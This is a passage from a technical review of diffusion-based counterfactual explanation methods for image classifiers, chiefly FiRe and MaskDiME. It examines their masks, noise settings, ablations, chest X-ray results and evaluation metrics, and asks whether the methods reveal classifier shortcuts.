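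A sharper image can be further from the original. As an illustration not taken from the papers, suppose a fine detail has standard deviation 0.1 and noise is added at t = 0.4. The blurry estimate keeps only 15 per cent of the detail's contrast. A perfect PMF restores the full contrast, but its detail has a correlation of only 0.15 with the original. Its expected squared error is 1.7 times the detail's variance, against 0.98 times for the blurry estimate. PMF therefore suits a classifier trained on sharp photographs, but FiRe still needs a mask to bring back the original hair and background.

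### One edit with FiRe

FiRe edits an image as follows:

1. Add noise to the original x once to obtain the starting state z⁽⁰⁾. The first clean image is x itself.
2. Compute the gradient of the target class's logit for each pixel of the clean image. Average it over 20 slightly perturbed copies, a method known as SmoothGrad.
3. Keep the pixels with the largest gradients (5 per cent for CelebA smiles), discard all but the largest connected group, and dilate that group by 2 pixels. The result is the current mask.
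4. Add the current mask to the hard mask, which contains every region selected so far.
5. Push the noisy state towards the target class inside the hard mask. Outside it, restore z⁽⁰⁾.
6. Predict a new clean image with PMF.
7. Blend this prediction into the original using the soft mask, which is the current mask with edges softened over 3 pixels.
8. Stop if the target class's probability is at least 0.85. Otherwise return to step 2, for at most 15 rounds in total.

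The push in step 5 follows the gradient of a loss with three terms: a classification term (weight 1.0), a perceptual term that keeps the content close to the original (weight 0.2), and a term that suppresses small artefacts (weight 0.01).

FiRe builds up its edit over several rounds, so it needs a hard mask that never shrinks. If it used only the current mask, a region that dropped out for one round would return to its starting state and lose its partly formed smile. The soft mask doesn't keep regions from earlier rounds. A change inside the hard mask but outside the current mask remains in the noisy state, and becomes visible only when the current mask covers that place again. Since the current mask is a single connected region, so is the visible edit.

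The size of the push also changes from round to round. Let k count the rounds from 0, let K = 15 be the maximum number, and let p_k be the current probability of the target class. Then

η_0 = 0.3 η

η_k = η · k/(K−1) · max(0, (0.85 − p_k)/0.85) for k ≥ 1

where η is 0.02. FiRe normalises the gradient first, so η_k controls the size of the push. If p_k stays at 0.1, the push is 0.0013 at k = 1 and 0.0126 at k = 10. If p_k has reached 0.8 by k = 10, the push is only 0.0008. Images that resist editing therefore get stronger guidance, and images close to the threshold get very little. The opening push of 0.006 is larger than any of the next four can be.

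### Testing the fixed noise level and the masks

Zeng and colleagues built up the method piece by piece on the CelebA-HQ smile task.

| Variant | FID | FS | MNAC | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guided step | 27.36 | 0.84 | 3.40 | 0.67 | 41.6% |
| 15 steps with falling noise | 31.49 | 0.85 | 2.98 | 0.81 | 90.3% |
| 15 steps at fixed noise | 19.13 | 0.88 | 2.95 | 0.88 | 95.2% |
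| Fixed noise, MaskDiME's mask type | 9.41 | 0.88 | 1.75 | 0.71 | 93.7% |
| Fixed noise, FiRe's masks | 3.97 | 0.91 | 1.44 | 0.68 | 99.9% |
| With adaptive guidance | 3.47 | 0.91 | 1.42 | 0.66 | 99.9% |
| With early stopping (FiRe) | 1.98 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 99.9% |

The comparison between falling and fixed noise tests the diagnosis most directly. Fixed noise gave more flips, more realistic images and slightly better face similarity, but the number of changed attributes fell only from 2.98 to 2.95. In Zeng and colleagues' difference map for one face, the edit spread less into the hair and background but was still diffuse. Fixed noise seems to help, but it doesn't localise the edit by itself. The paper doesn't give the noise level at which the falling-noise run started, so that run may have done worse partly because it started with more noise.

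The masks did much more to limit the edit. MaskDiME-style masks reduced the number of changed attributes from 2.95 to 1.75, and FiRe's masks reduced it to 1.44. FiRe's masks also raised the flip rate above that of the unmasked version, which is surprising because a mask restricts the edit. MaskDiME-style masks lowered the flip rate slightly, so the hard mask's memory may explain the increase. But FiRe's masks also differ in keeping only the largest region and softening its edges, and the ablation doesn't test these features separately.

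Early stopping improved FID from 3.47 to 1.98 and reduced the number of changed attributes from 1.42 to 1.22. COUT fell from 0.66 to 0.62, as expected when the edit stops before the classifier becomes more confident. In DiME's ablation, by contrast, stopping at the first flip increased the L1 distance.

Early stopping matters in FiRe even though adaptive guidance already shrinks to zero once the target probability reaches 0.85, probably because of the masks. Without early stopping, FiRe keeps computing new masks from the edited image, so the visible region can move. If part of the smile disappears as a result, the probability may drop below 0.85, and guidance starts again in a later round, when pushes are stronger.

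FiRe uses a probability threshold of 0.85, although in a two-class task the prediction already changes at 0.5. The higher threshold gives a safety margin, but it probably makes the edits larger than needed to change the prediction. Zeng and colleagues describe FiRe's result as the earliest sufficient counterfactual, but they didn't test other thresholds.

The FiRe paper does test the maximum number of rounds, K. FiRe flipped 92.4 per cent of predictions with K = 5, 99.1 per cent with K = 10 and 99.9 per cent with K = 15. Raising K to 20 gave no further flips and lowered face similarity from 0.93 to 0.90. More than 99 per cent of successful edits finished within 10 rounds, so few images used the whole allowance. Changing K also affects the early rounds, because the formula for η_k divides by K−1, so a larger K makes the guidance increase more slowly.

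### Less noise did not give a smaller edit

In another test, Zeng and colleagues changed the fixed noise level. The table adds the equivalent ᾱ for comparison with the diffusion methods.

| Noise level t | Equivalent ᾱ | FID | FS | MNAC | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 5.37 | 0.87 | 3.16 | 87.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 1.98 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 8.14 | 0.91 | 1.78 | 99.9% |
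| 0.8 | 0.06 | 12.6 | 0.87 | 2.20 | 99.9% |

Above t = 0.4, the results followed the usual pattern, with more noise making the images less realistic and changing more attributes without flipping more predictions. Below 0.4, the pattern reversed. Compared with t = 0.4, FiRe at t = 0.2 flipped fewer predictions and changed more than twice as many attributes. Face similarity was also lower, the same as at t = 0.8.

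Zeng and colleagues attribute the lower flip rate to the small noise level, which they say preserves the input but leaves too little room for editing. However, the attribute count and face similarity show that the input was not preserved well. Early stopping and adaptive guidance may explain the poor preservation. If PMF has little freedom to turn a push into a smile, the probability stays low, so FiRe runs more rounds and pushes harder each time. With so little noise, PMF may also retain the accumulated pushes as artefacts instead of removing them.

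In DiME's depth ablation, less noise gave smaller changes but also left fewer guided steps. FiRe can run all 15 rounds at any noise level, so the best level for a small edit is one at which the classifier's decision changes easily, which isn't necessarily the lowest.

The values 0.2 and 0.4 are far apart, and Zeng and colleagues made this comparison on only one task. The row for t = 0.4 exactly matches the paper's main result for that task, which suggests that they compared the settings on the same images they used for the final evaluation. This overlap may make the main result slightly optimistic, but the advantage of 0.4 is too large for the overlap to explain all of it.

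### Removing pacemakers from chest X-rays

FiRe's only test on images other than faces uses CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Weng and colleagues had used FastDiME to remove pacemakers from its images. Zeng and colleagues repeated the task at 512 by 512 pixels and ran all the older methods themselves, because no comparable results existed at that resolution.

| Method | FID | L1 | S³ | Flip rate |
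|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 51.7 | 0.088 | 0.902 | 97.7% |
| FastDiME | 29.2 | 0.058 | 0.927 | 100.0% |
| FastDiME-2 | 30.4 | 0.069 | 0.881 | 99.8% |
| FastDiME-2+ | 38.1 | 0.052 | 0.928 | 100.0% |
| MaskDiME | 22.0 | 0.053 | 0.935 | 100.0% |
| FiRe | 17.4 | 0.049 | 0.951 | 100.0% |

FiRe's edits were the most realistic and the closest to the originals, though its advantage in L1 was small (0.049, compared with 0.052 for FastDiME-2+). The classifier's confidence changed by an average of 0.95 to 0.96 for every method, so FiRe's smaller edits affected the classifier about as much as the others did. FiRe's average also means that the last push usually carried the probability well past 0.85.

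The experiment is limited to one object and one classifier. The older methods used settings from other image sizes, and their developers might have tuned them better for this one. FiRe also used a PMF model trained on these X-rays, so a better generator may explain part of its lower FID.

More importantly, the classifier in this test was trained to detect pacemakers, so the object to remove was known in advance. A flipped prediction means only that the classifier no longer detects a pacemaker. Weng and colleagues went on to test a separate diagnostic classifier for shortcuts, but Zeng and colleagues did not. Their result shows that FiRe can erase a known object while changing little else. This is a useful step in testing for a shortcut, but it doesn't show that FiRe can discover one.

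### The cost of training and tuning

Once it had a trained PMF model, FiRe produced 1,000 CelebA smile counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes. It took about a third as long as MaskDiME on the same hardware and used about an eighth as many arithmetic operations.

However, FiRe needs a new PMF model for each dataset, whereas MaskDiME can use an existing diffusion model. Training the PMF model on four GPUs took 20.4 hours for CelebA, 12.0 for CelebA-HQ and 8.5 for CheXpert. FiRe saves about 13 minutes per 1,000 CelebA images compared with MaskDiME, so it must generate roughly 96,000 counterfactuals to make up for the 20.4 hours of training. MaskDiME would be much quicker overall for explaining a few hundred decisions on a new dataset if a suitable diffusion model already exists.

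Training may take longer than the paper suggests. The paper describes one PMF model per dataset, but the code released by Zeng and colleagues includes five models, with separate ones for smiling and age on both face datasets. If each attribute needs its own model, the training time for faces doubles.

In both methods, someone must also choose what percentage of pixels the mask selects. FiRe uses 5 per cent for CelebA smiles, 12 per cent for age and 20 per cent for pacemakers, although the example command in its released code uses 8 per cent for age. MaskDiME uses 5 per cent for smiles and 10 per cent for everything else. According to its supplement, the values for faces reflect how much of the face each attribute typically occupies.

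This choice assumes how much of the image the classifier uses. A smile covers a small part of a face, but a classifier that predicts smiling may be using something larger, such as the lighting. A mask the size of a mouth will tend to produce an explanation of that size. With an unfamiliar classifier, it would be safer to try several mask sizes and check whether the explanation changes.

### What gradient masks can miss

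A gradient measures how much the classifier's score changes when a pixel changes by a tiny amount. A counterfactual makes larger changes, and the pixels with the largest gradients don't always affect the score most when the changes are that large.

One problem is saturation, where a feature already provides so much evidence that a little more or less makes no difference. As an illustration, suppose that a classifier's score for "smiling" is

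min(1, m + c) + 0.01 h

where m is the evidence from the mouth, c the evidence from the cheeks and h a small contribution from the hair. If m is 1.2 and c is 0.4, the sum is well above the limit of 1. Small changes to the mouth or cheeks then have no effect, so their gradients are zero. The hair has the only non-zero gradient, and the mask selects the hair, even though the classifier relies mostly on the mouth.

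The mask doesn't show when this happens, because it always selects the same percentage of pixels, however small their gradients. The guidance misses the same regions as the mask. Without a mask, the denoiser might still redraw the mouth by chance and bring the sum below the limit, but MaskDiME would restore the original mouth at every step.

The fading that Guo and colleagues observed is a milder problem. If the loss is based on the log-probability of the target class, its gradient in a two-class task is proportional to 1−p, where p is that probability. As p approaches 1, the gradient shrinks by the same factor at every pixel, so the pixel ranking and the mask stay the same. Saturation inside the network can affect some features and not others, which changes the ranking.

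Integrated Gradients, RCSB's default, is less vulnerable because its path starts from a blank image, where the evidence is still below the limit. Guo and colleagues decided against it because each map takes dozens of passes through the classifier, which is too slow to repeat at every step. FiRe averages over 20 perturbed copies, which takes less computation but helps only if some perturbations are large enough to bring the evidence below the limit. The flip rates of 99 per cent and more suggest that saturation seldom prevented a flip in these tests, but they don't measure whether the masks missed important evidence.

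A mask can miss a cue spread over a large area, because each pixel may have only a small effect. Suppose a face classifier responds to 900 pixels around the mouth, with a weight of 0.002 each, and to 8,000 background pixels, with a weight of 0.001 each. Changing all the mouth pixels by 0.5 changes the score by 0.9, while the same change to the background changes it by 4.0. But a mask that selects the top 5 per cent of pixels, or 819, lies entirely within the mouth region. The counterfactual will show a changed mouth, and the viewer won't learn that the background has more than four times as much influence.

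Adding up gradients within square cells, as RCSB does, wouldn't solve this, because a cell in the background would still have a lower total than a cell at the mouth. Increasing k would eventually add the background to MaskDiME's mask, but it might not add it to FiRe's, because FiRe keeps only the largest connected group of pixels. If a classifier judges age by grey hair and by wrinkles around the eyes, and the two regions don't touch, a finished FiRe counterfactual can show changes in only one of them.

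Guo and colleagues cite as an advantage that MaskDiME's edits match a SmoothGrad map of the regions important to the classifier. The match is weak evidence because MaskDiME uses the classifier's gradients to decide where it may edit, and a SmoothGrad map is an average of such gradients. The map would therefore tend to miss the same saturated or spread-out cues as MaskDiME. A stronger test would use a classifier known to rely on a background shortcut and check whether the counterfactuals reveal it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, without known correct answers, it is hard to verify that a counterfactual shows the true cause of a decision.

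## How edit size trades against flipping the prediction

A mask removes candidate edits and adds none. Let S be the set of realistic images that the classifier assigns to the target class, and let S_R be the images in S that match the original outside the mask R. Every image in S_R is also in S, so

min d(x′, x) over S_R ≥ min d(x′, x) over S

Adding a mask therefore cannot lower the smallest distance at which the prediction flips, and may raise it. If S_R is empty, no flip is possible. Yet in face tests, RCSB, MaskDiME and FiRe, which use masks, produce counterfactuals closer to the original than those of DiME, which doesn't use one.

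### A classifier with two features

A small example, not taken from the papers, shows how both can be true. Let m be the change to a person's mouth and b the change to the background, both 0 in the original. The classifier predicts "smiling" when

3m + 4b ≥ 5

Without a mask, the smallest edit in Euclidean distance that flips the prediction is m = 0.6 and b = 0.8, at a distance of 1. A mask that limits edits to the mouth keeps b at 0, so m has to reach 5/3, and the distance rises to 1.67. If a mouth can't realistically change by more than 1.5, the masked edit can't flip the prediction, while the unmasked one still can.

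Real samplers don't find the smallest edit. Suppose the denoiser also redraws the hair, which this classifier ignores, and adds a change of 1.5 there. The unmasked edit is then at a distance of √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.80. The mask restores the hair, so the masked edit stays at 1.67, which is closer to the original. Masking gives the closer edit here whenever redrawing the hair adds a change of more than 4/3. DiME's unguided control suggests that redrawn detail makes up a large part of real edits too.

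For any linear classifier with weights w, restricting the edit to a mask multiplies the smallest Euclidean distance needed to flip the prediction by ‖w‖/‖w_R‖, where w_R contains the weights inside the mask. The factor is 5/3 in the example, and a mask containing a quarter of the total squared weight would double the distance. Gradient-based masks keep the factor low because they select the pixels with the largest weights.

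How much a mask increases the size of the smallest edit also depends on the distance measure. Under L1, the smallest edit changes only the background, the feature with the largest weight, by 1.25. A mask that restricts the edit to the background therefore adds no distance, while one that restricts it to the mouth raises the distance to 1.67.

Masks seem to block some flips. Sobieski and colleagues flipped the prediction for fewer zebra and sorrel images with randomly shaped regions than with regions chosen by attribution, although they also used weaker guidance for the random shapes.

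### Six methods on the same faces

Zeng and colleagues compared FiRe with earlier methods on four face tasks. Each cell below gives the value for smiling, then the value for age. FS is face similarity, MNAC is the mean number of attributes changed, and CD is the Correlation Difference. Lower is better for the last three columns. An asterisk marks flip rates that match Weng and colleagues' measurements in the FastDiME paper.

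| Method | Flip rate (%) | FS | MNAC | FID | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | | | | | |
| DiME | 97.2* / 99.0* | 0.73 / 0.67 | 3.72 / 3.13 | 3.17 / 4.15 | 2.30 / 3.27 |
| ACE, ℓ1 | 97.6* / 96.2* | 0.87 / 0.78 | 2.94 / 3.20 | 1.27 / 1.45 | 1.73 / 2.94 |
| ACE, ℓ2 | 84.3* / 77.5* | 0.87 / 0.80 | 2.77 / 2.94 | 1.90 / 2.08 | 1.56 / 2.82 |
| RCSB | 99.8 / 99.3 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 2.24 / 2.14 | 2.98 / 2.94 | 2.78 / 3.63 |
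| MaskDiME | 100.0 / 100.0 | 0.91 / 0.83 | 2.78 / 2.22 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 2.41 / 3.21 |
| FiRe | 100.0 / 100.0 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 1.71 / 1.81 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 2.59 / 3.43 |
| **CelebA-HQ** | | | | | |
| DiME | 97.0 / 97.0 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 2.63 / 2.10 | 18.1 / 18.7 | 1.82 / 4.29 |
| ACE, ℓ1 | 95.0 / 95.0 | 0.89 / 0.81 | 1.56 / 1.53 | 3.21 / 5.31 | 2.61 / 5.40 |
| ACE, ℓ2 | 95.0 / 95.0 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.87 / 1.92 | 6.93 / 16.4 | 2.21 / 4.21 |
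| TIME | 97.1 / 89.9 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 2.97 / 4.19 | 11.0 / 20.9 | 2.32 / 4.29 |
| RCSB | 98.9 / 99.4 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 1.22 / 1.47 | 3.04 / 4.92 | 3.22 / 5.16 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4 / 99.6 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 1.41 / 1.82 | 2.51 / 4.43 | 2.67 / 4.67 |
| FiRe | 99.9 / 99.9 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 1.22 / 1.46 | 1.98 / 3.02 | 2.58 / 4.72 |

Most of these figures were probably measured separately. The rows for the older methods are identical to those in the MaskDiME paper, where Guo and colleagues say they took them from earlier publications. Zeng and colleagues describe rerunning the older methods only for the timings and the chest X-rays. DiME's own paper gives slightly different flip rates for CelebA.

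Flip rates for the same method can vary widely between evaluations. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) copied the results of some older methods but seem to have run DiME and ACE themselves. Their DiME flipped 97.6 per cent of smile predictions but only 73.1 per cent of age predictions, and the age figure is about 26 percentage points lower than in the other two reports. Differences of one or two points between methods in the table therefore mean little.

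On all four tasks, RCSB, MaskDiME and FiRe have both the highest face similarity and the highest flip rates. The pattern also holds for driving scenes from BDD100K, where DiME flipped 90.5 per cent of decisions with an S³ of 0.95, while MaskDiME flipped all of them with an S³ of 0.99.

Keeping edits small lowers the flip rate mainly within a single method. DiME and TIME, for example, flip fewer predictions at a smaller noise depth. A better method can make smaller edits and also flip more predictions, because the older methods change the image much more than necessary. With flip rates this close to 100 per cent, any drawback of small edits would have to show up in a measure other than flip rate.

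### Fewer changed attributes or missed correlations

On the CelebA-HQ smile task, DiME has the lowest CD in the table at 1.82, compared with 2.58 for FiRe and 3.22 for RCSB. DiME also changes more than twice as many attributes as either of them. Jeanneret and colleagues objected to MNAC because a method can score better on it by missing correlated features. On this view, RCSB and FiRe change fewer attributes but leave out part of the explanation.

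Guo and colleagues suggest that local constraints may be why MaskDiME has a higher CD than DiME and ACE. Zeng and colleagues relate FiRe's score to its early stopping, which keeps the first sufficient edit and avoids stronger changes in correlated attributes.

The ablations give these explanations little support. On the CelebA-HQ smile task, FiRe's fixed-noise procedure had a CD of 2.41 without a mask. Adding masks raised this to 2.46, then adaptive guidance raised it to 2.51 and early stopping to 2.58. Together, these controls account for 0.17 of the 0.76 by which FiRe trails DiME, although they more than halved the number of changed attributes. In MaskDiME's ablation on CelebA smiles, masks improved CD, which was 4.20 with strong guidance and no mask, 2.03 with a fixed mask and 2.41 with the complete method.

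Other rows of the table also don't fit a simple trade-off. On CelebA smiles, ACE has a lower CD than DiME and changes fewer attributes, even though ACE uses a mask. Qiao and colleagues found the reverse order for CD in their runs, with 1.99 for DiME and 2.05 for ACE. But they describe CD as the average number of non-target attributes altered by mistake, which sounds more like MNAC, so their figures may not measure the same thing.

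A more basic problem is that CD compares the edits with correlations in the dataset's labels, and the classifier may rely on an attribute more or less than those correlations suggest. The size of this problem follows from the definition. Suppose that half the edits add a smile and half remove one. In a share r of them, a second attribute, such as high cheekbones, changes in the same direction, and otherwise it doesn't change. The correlation between the two series of changes is then

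c′ = r / √r = √r

If smiles and high cheekbones correlate at 0.5 in the labels, the best possible CD requires the cheekbones to change in exactly 25 per cent of the edits.

Suppose the classifier relies so heavily on cheekbones that every faithful edit has to change them. Then c′ = 1, and the attribute adds |0.5 − 1| = 0.5 to CD. A method that never changes the cheekbones has c′ = 0 and also adds 0.5. (The correlation is undefined if an attribute never changes, but zero is the natural choice.) CD therefore gives the same penalty to a method that always exposes the shortcut and one that always hides it. If the label correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the method that hides it would score better, with a penalty of 0.3 rather than 0.7.

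Both metrics also depend on the oracle network that recognises the attributes. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that using this network assumes the attributes are unrelated, but many attributes in CelebA are correlated. If the oracle has learned to recognise high cheekbones partly from smiles, an edit to the mouth alone will count as two changed attributes.

DiME's lower CD therefore doesn't show that it reveals more of what the classifier uses than RCSB does. Finding out which method reveals more requires a classifier whose shortcuts are known.

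### A shortcut outside the mask

The earlier example can show what a mask hides. Call its classifier A, and let classifier B ignore the background:

A predicts "smiling" when 3m + 4b ≥ 5

B predicts "smiling" when 3m ≥ 5

Only classifier A uses the background as a shortcut. With a mask fixed on the mouth, b stays at 0 and both classifiers' rules become 3m ≥ 5. A and B then give the same answer and the same gradient for every image the method can try, so from the same starting noise it will produce the same counterfactual for both. Improving the sampler or the guidance can't help, because A and B differ only in how they use the background, which the mask prevents the method from changing.

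The shortcut does make the size of the mouth edit vary between photographs. Let b now stand for the original brightness of a photograph's background. The mouth must change by (5 − 4b)/3 to flip A's prediction, which is 1.67 at b = 0, 1.00 at b = 0.5 and 0.33 at b = 1. For B it is always 1.67. Each counterfactual on its own would still show only a changed mouth, but an auditor who suspects the background could compare the size of the mouth edit between bright and dark photographs. This works only if the method stops close to the smallest edit that flips the prediction.

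A gradient-based mask would select the background for classifier A, because 4 is larger than 3. The danger is greatest when someone chooses the region by what should matter, or when the background's influence is spread so thinly across its pixels that the mask doesn't select them.

Counterfactuals made without a mask can still fail to reveal a shortcut. In Bender and Morik's test on synthetic squares, where background brightness was the planted shortcut, neither DiME, which has no mask, nor ACE, which has one, produced counterfactuals that helped repair the classifier.

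Bender and colleagues found a shortcut that nobody had planted by editing semantic components instead of regions. Their classifier distinguished freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs. They ranked 6,144 components by how often editing each one flipped the label, counting only edits shown to have moved the component as intended. One component, labelled "tracks", produced 40 such flips. The example images showed that it stood for a central view down a receding track, so rails elsewhere didn't count. Retraining the classifier with these counterfactuals raised its accuracy, averaged over all combinations of class and tracks, from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent.

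A camera angle has no outline, so no mask could have isolated this shortcut. The edits that revealed it also often rearranged the whole scene, so they would have scored poorly on most closeness measures. Bender and colleagues note a similar limit in SCE, the gradient-based method they compare with DiDAE. It can isolate and vary features only when they occupy separate places in the image.

Qiao and colleagues' method, CECAS, deliberately discourages edits to shortcut features. It splits the classifier's internal features into a part assumed to cause the label and a "spurious" part, then trains a second classifier to predict the label from the spurious part alone. CECAS penalizes edits that change this second classifier's output. Qiao and colleagues accept that the classifier under study may rely on spurious features but argue that changing those features often doesn't give a meaningful or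 actionable explanation.

That is reasonable for someone who wants to know which real change would alter a decision, but it defeats the purpose of auditing the classifier. When ACE made young faces look old, some women received dark patches on their chins. Qiao and colleagues attribute these patches to the link between beards and age among men in the data, and count them as artefacts that CECAS avoids. If the age classifier had learned to associate beards with old age, the patches would be the most informative part of the image. On CelebA smiles, a heavier penalty also lowered the flip rate, so some of the lost flips may have depended on features that the method is designed to protect.

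Different noise can lead to different edits, so repeated runs offer another chance to notice a shortcut. Masks reduce that chance. Across five runs on the same image, Guo and colleagues measured an average LPIPS distance between runs of 0.214 for DiME, 0.040 for MaskDiME and 0.017 for ACE's ℓ1 version. Some of DiME's diversity comes from irrelevant changes to the background, but LPIPS doesn't separate these from changes that expose a second cue.

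### Scores that favour small edits

Several common measures make small edits look better than they are, partly because many papers compute closeness and realism only on successful flips. For example, the published form of DiVE, the older method that DiME replaced, preserved the person's identity in 97.3 per cent of smile edits. Jeanneret and colleagues recomputed its counterfactuals and found that it had flipped only 44.6 per cent of predictions. Running it for 100 optimisation steps raised the flip rate to 92.0 per cent, but the identity score fell to 73.4 per cent. For age edits, the identity score fell from 98.2 to 52.2 per cent. Longer optimisation also makes larger changes to easy images, so counting only successful flips probably explains only part of these drops.

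When edit size is averaged only over the images a method flips, a method that flips more images can look worse. Suppose half the images need an edit of size 1 to flip and half need an edit of size 3. A method that flips only the easy half has an average edit size of 1. A second method that makes the same edits to the easy half and also flips the hard half has an average of 2, so it looks worse. Comparing the methods only on images that both flip removes the problem. Another solution is to report, for each edit size, the share of all images flipped by an edit of that size or smaller.

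FID also favours small edits. On the CelebA-HQ age task, RCSB has a much better FID than DiME (4.92 against 18.7), but the two are almost equal on sFID (27.3 and 27.8), which leaves out each edit's own original. On the smile task, FiRe still clearly leads DiME on sFID, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of nine to about 1.5. Part of the shrinkage is unavoidable, because even two sets of unedited photographs differ somewhat. Guo and colleagues list FID's bias towards small edits as a limitation of their evaluation.

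The size of an edit also depends on the probability at which a method stops. In the two-feature example, let the classifier's probability be a logistic function of the score 3m + 4b − 5. The smallest edit that flips the prediction has a distance of 1 and reaches a probability of 0.5. Reaching 0.85, FiRe's stopping threshold, takes a distance of 1.35, and reaching 0.98 takes 1.78. A method can therefore stay closer to the original by stopping earlier. FiRe's COUT on CelebA smiles is 0.57, compared with 0.87 for MaskDiME, so some of FiRe's advantage in closeness may come from its stopping rule. Stopping every method at the same probability would make the comparison fairer.

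An invisible adversarial perturbation that flips every prediction would score very well on most of these measures, with a flip rate of 100 per cent, a face similarity near 1 and a low FID. Its MNAC would be near zero unless it also fooled the oracle. Of the five measures in the table, only CD might detect it, and CD has the faults described above.

### Whether other classifiers agree

Showing the edited images to other classifiers is a more direct way to detect adversarial edits. Väth and colleagues did this with 50 validation photographs from each of six ImageNet classes. They used DVCE to edit each photograph to show a similar class, such as changing a cheetah into a leopard, and recorded how often other trained networks assigned the result to the target class. They repeated the experiment without DVCE's separate robust classifier.

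| Classifier explained | Gradients | Flip rate | Other networks agree | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | With robust classifier | 95% | 28–54% | 0.29 |
| ConvNeXt | Own only | 83% | 1–20% | 0.25 |
| Swin | With robust classifier | 90% | 30–64% | 0.29 |
| Swin | Own only | 71% | 1–28% | 0.25 |
| AlexNet | With robust classifier | 99% | 32–43% | 0.32 |
| AlexNet | Own only | 98% | 3–10% | 0.28 |
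| Robust ResNet50 | Own only | 84% | 65–76% | 0.38 |

Edits made with a classifier's own gradients alone were closer to the originals, but other networks rarely agreed with the new prediction. This was clearest for AlexNet, where removing the robust classifier barely changed the flip rate and improved LPIPS from 0.32 to 0.28, but reduced the other networks' agreement from at least 32 per cent to at most 10 per cent.

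Edits made for the robust classifier were the largest and transferred best. Väth and colleagues conclude that a small change may fool the classifier under study without turning the image into the target class.

With the robust classifier's help, even the random network reached 14 to 23 per cent agreement, so ConvNeXt's 28 to 54 per cent is only moderately better. The networks used to check the edits also misclassify ordinary photographs, which limits how much agreement to expect. The robust ResNet50 classifies 57.9 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly and Swin 87.3 per cent, so 28 per cent agreement from the ResNet50 is weaker evidence against the edits than the same rate from Swin would be.

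Väth and colleagues also tried unrelated target classes, such as turning a cheetah into a pizza. Because these targets were farther from the original images, the edits became larger, yet Swin's flip rate fell from 90 to 55 per cent. The edits also transferred less well to ConvNeXt, whose agreement with them fell from 64 to about 30 per cent.

Low agreement may mean that the edit is adversarial, or that it shows a feature one classifier really relies on and the others don't. Väth and colleagues prefer the second explanation and say that low agreement should reduce trust in the classifier rather than in the method. For the edits made without robust gradients, the first explanation seems at least as likely, because agreement was often close to zero.

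A retrained copy of the same classifier would help separate the two, because it should learn the same shortcuts from the same data but may not respond to the same fine noise. The evaluation of DiDAE included this check, but the comparison between FiRe and the other face methods did not. It would be easy to add, since the oracle used for MNAC already classifies smiles. The papers could report how often the oracle's smile prediction also changes.

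### Whether people learn anything from them

Agreement between classifiers doesn't show that a person understands the explanation. In the small studies of RCSB and DVCE, participants said which edits they preferred and what they could see in them. Neither study tested whether smaller edits help people predict what the classifier will do.

Other work suggests that automatic scores are a poor substitute for such a test. Bender and colleagues cite user studies in which saliency maps helped people judge a model's decisions no better than the nearest training examples did, and automatic scores hardly predicted how useful a map was. Counterfactuals may do better, but their closeness scores also need validation in user studies.

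*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) proposes editing whole concepts, one step at a time, without access to the classifier's internals. It reports a human evaluation that found a gap between human reasoning and the behaviour of the classifiers tested, which included convolutional networks, vision transformers and large vision-language models. An edit that looks sufficient to a person may therefore differ from the one the classifier needs. If so, selecting counterfactuals because people find them sensible could hide the cases where the classifier behaves strangely.

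Qiao and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of human judges to rate edits from 1 to 10 for validity, sparsity, closeness and realism. CECAS had the highest average on seven of eight tasks. On CelebA smiles, the averages were 8.24 for CECAS, 8.14 for ACE and 7.49 for DiME. But the researchers asked GPT-4o to assess whether the changed regions were necessary or causally relevant. If it does this from general knowledge, it will favor smile edits that change the mouth and mark down an edit that correctly reveals a classifier's reliance on the background.

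A better test would give people counterfactuals for a classifier with a planted shortcut, then ask them to predict its labels on new photographs. Comparing tightly masked edits with looser ones would show directly whether staying closer to the original image helps people or hides what they need to see.
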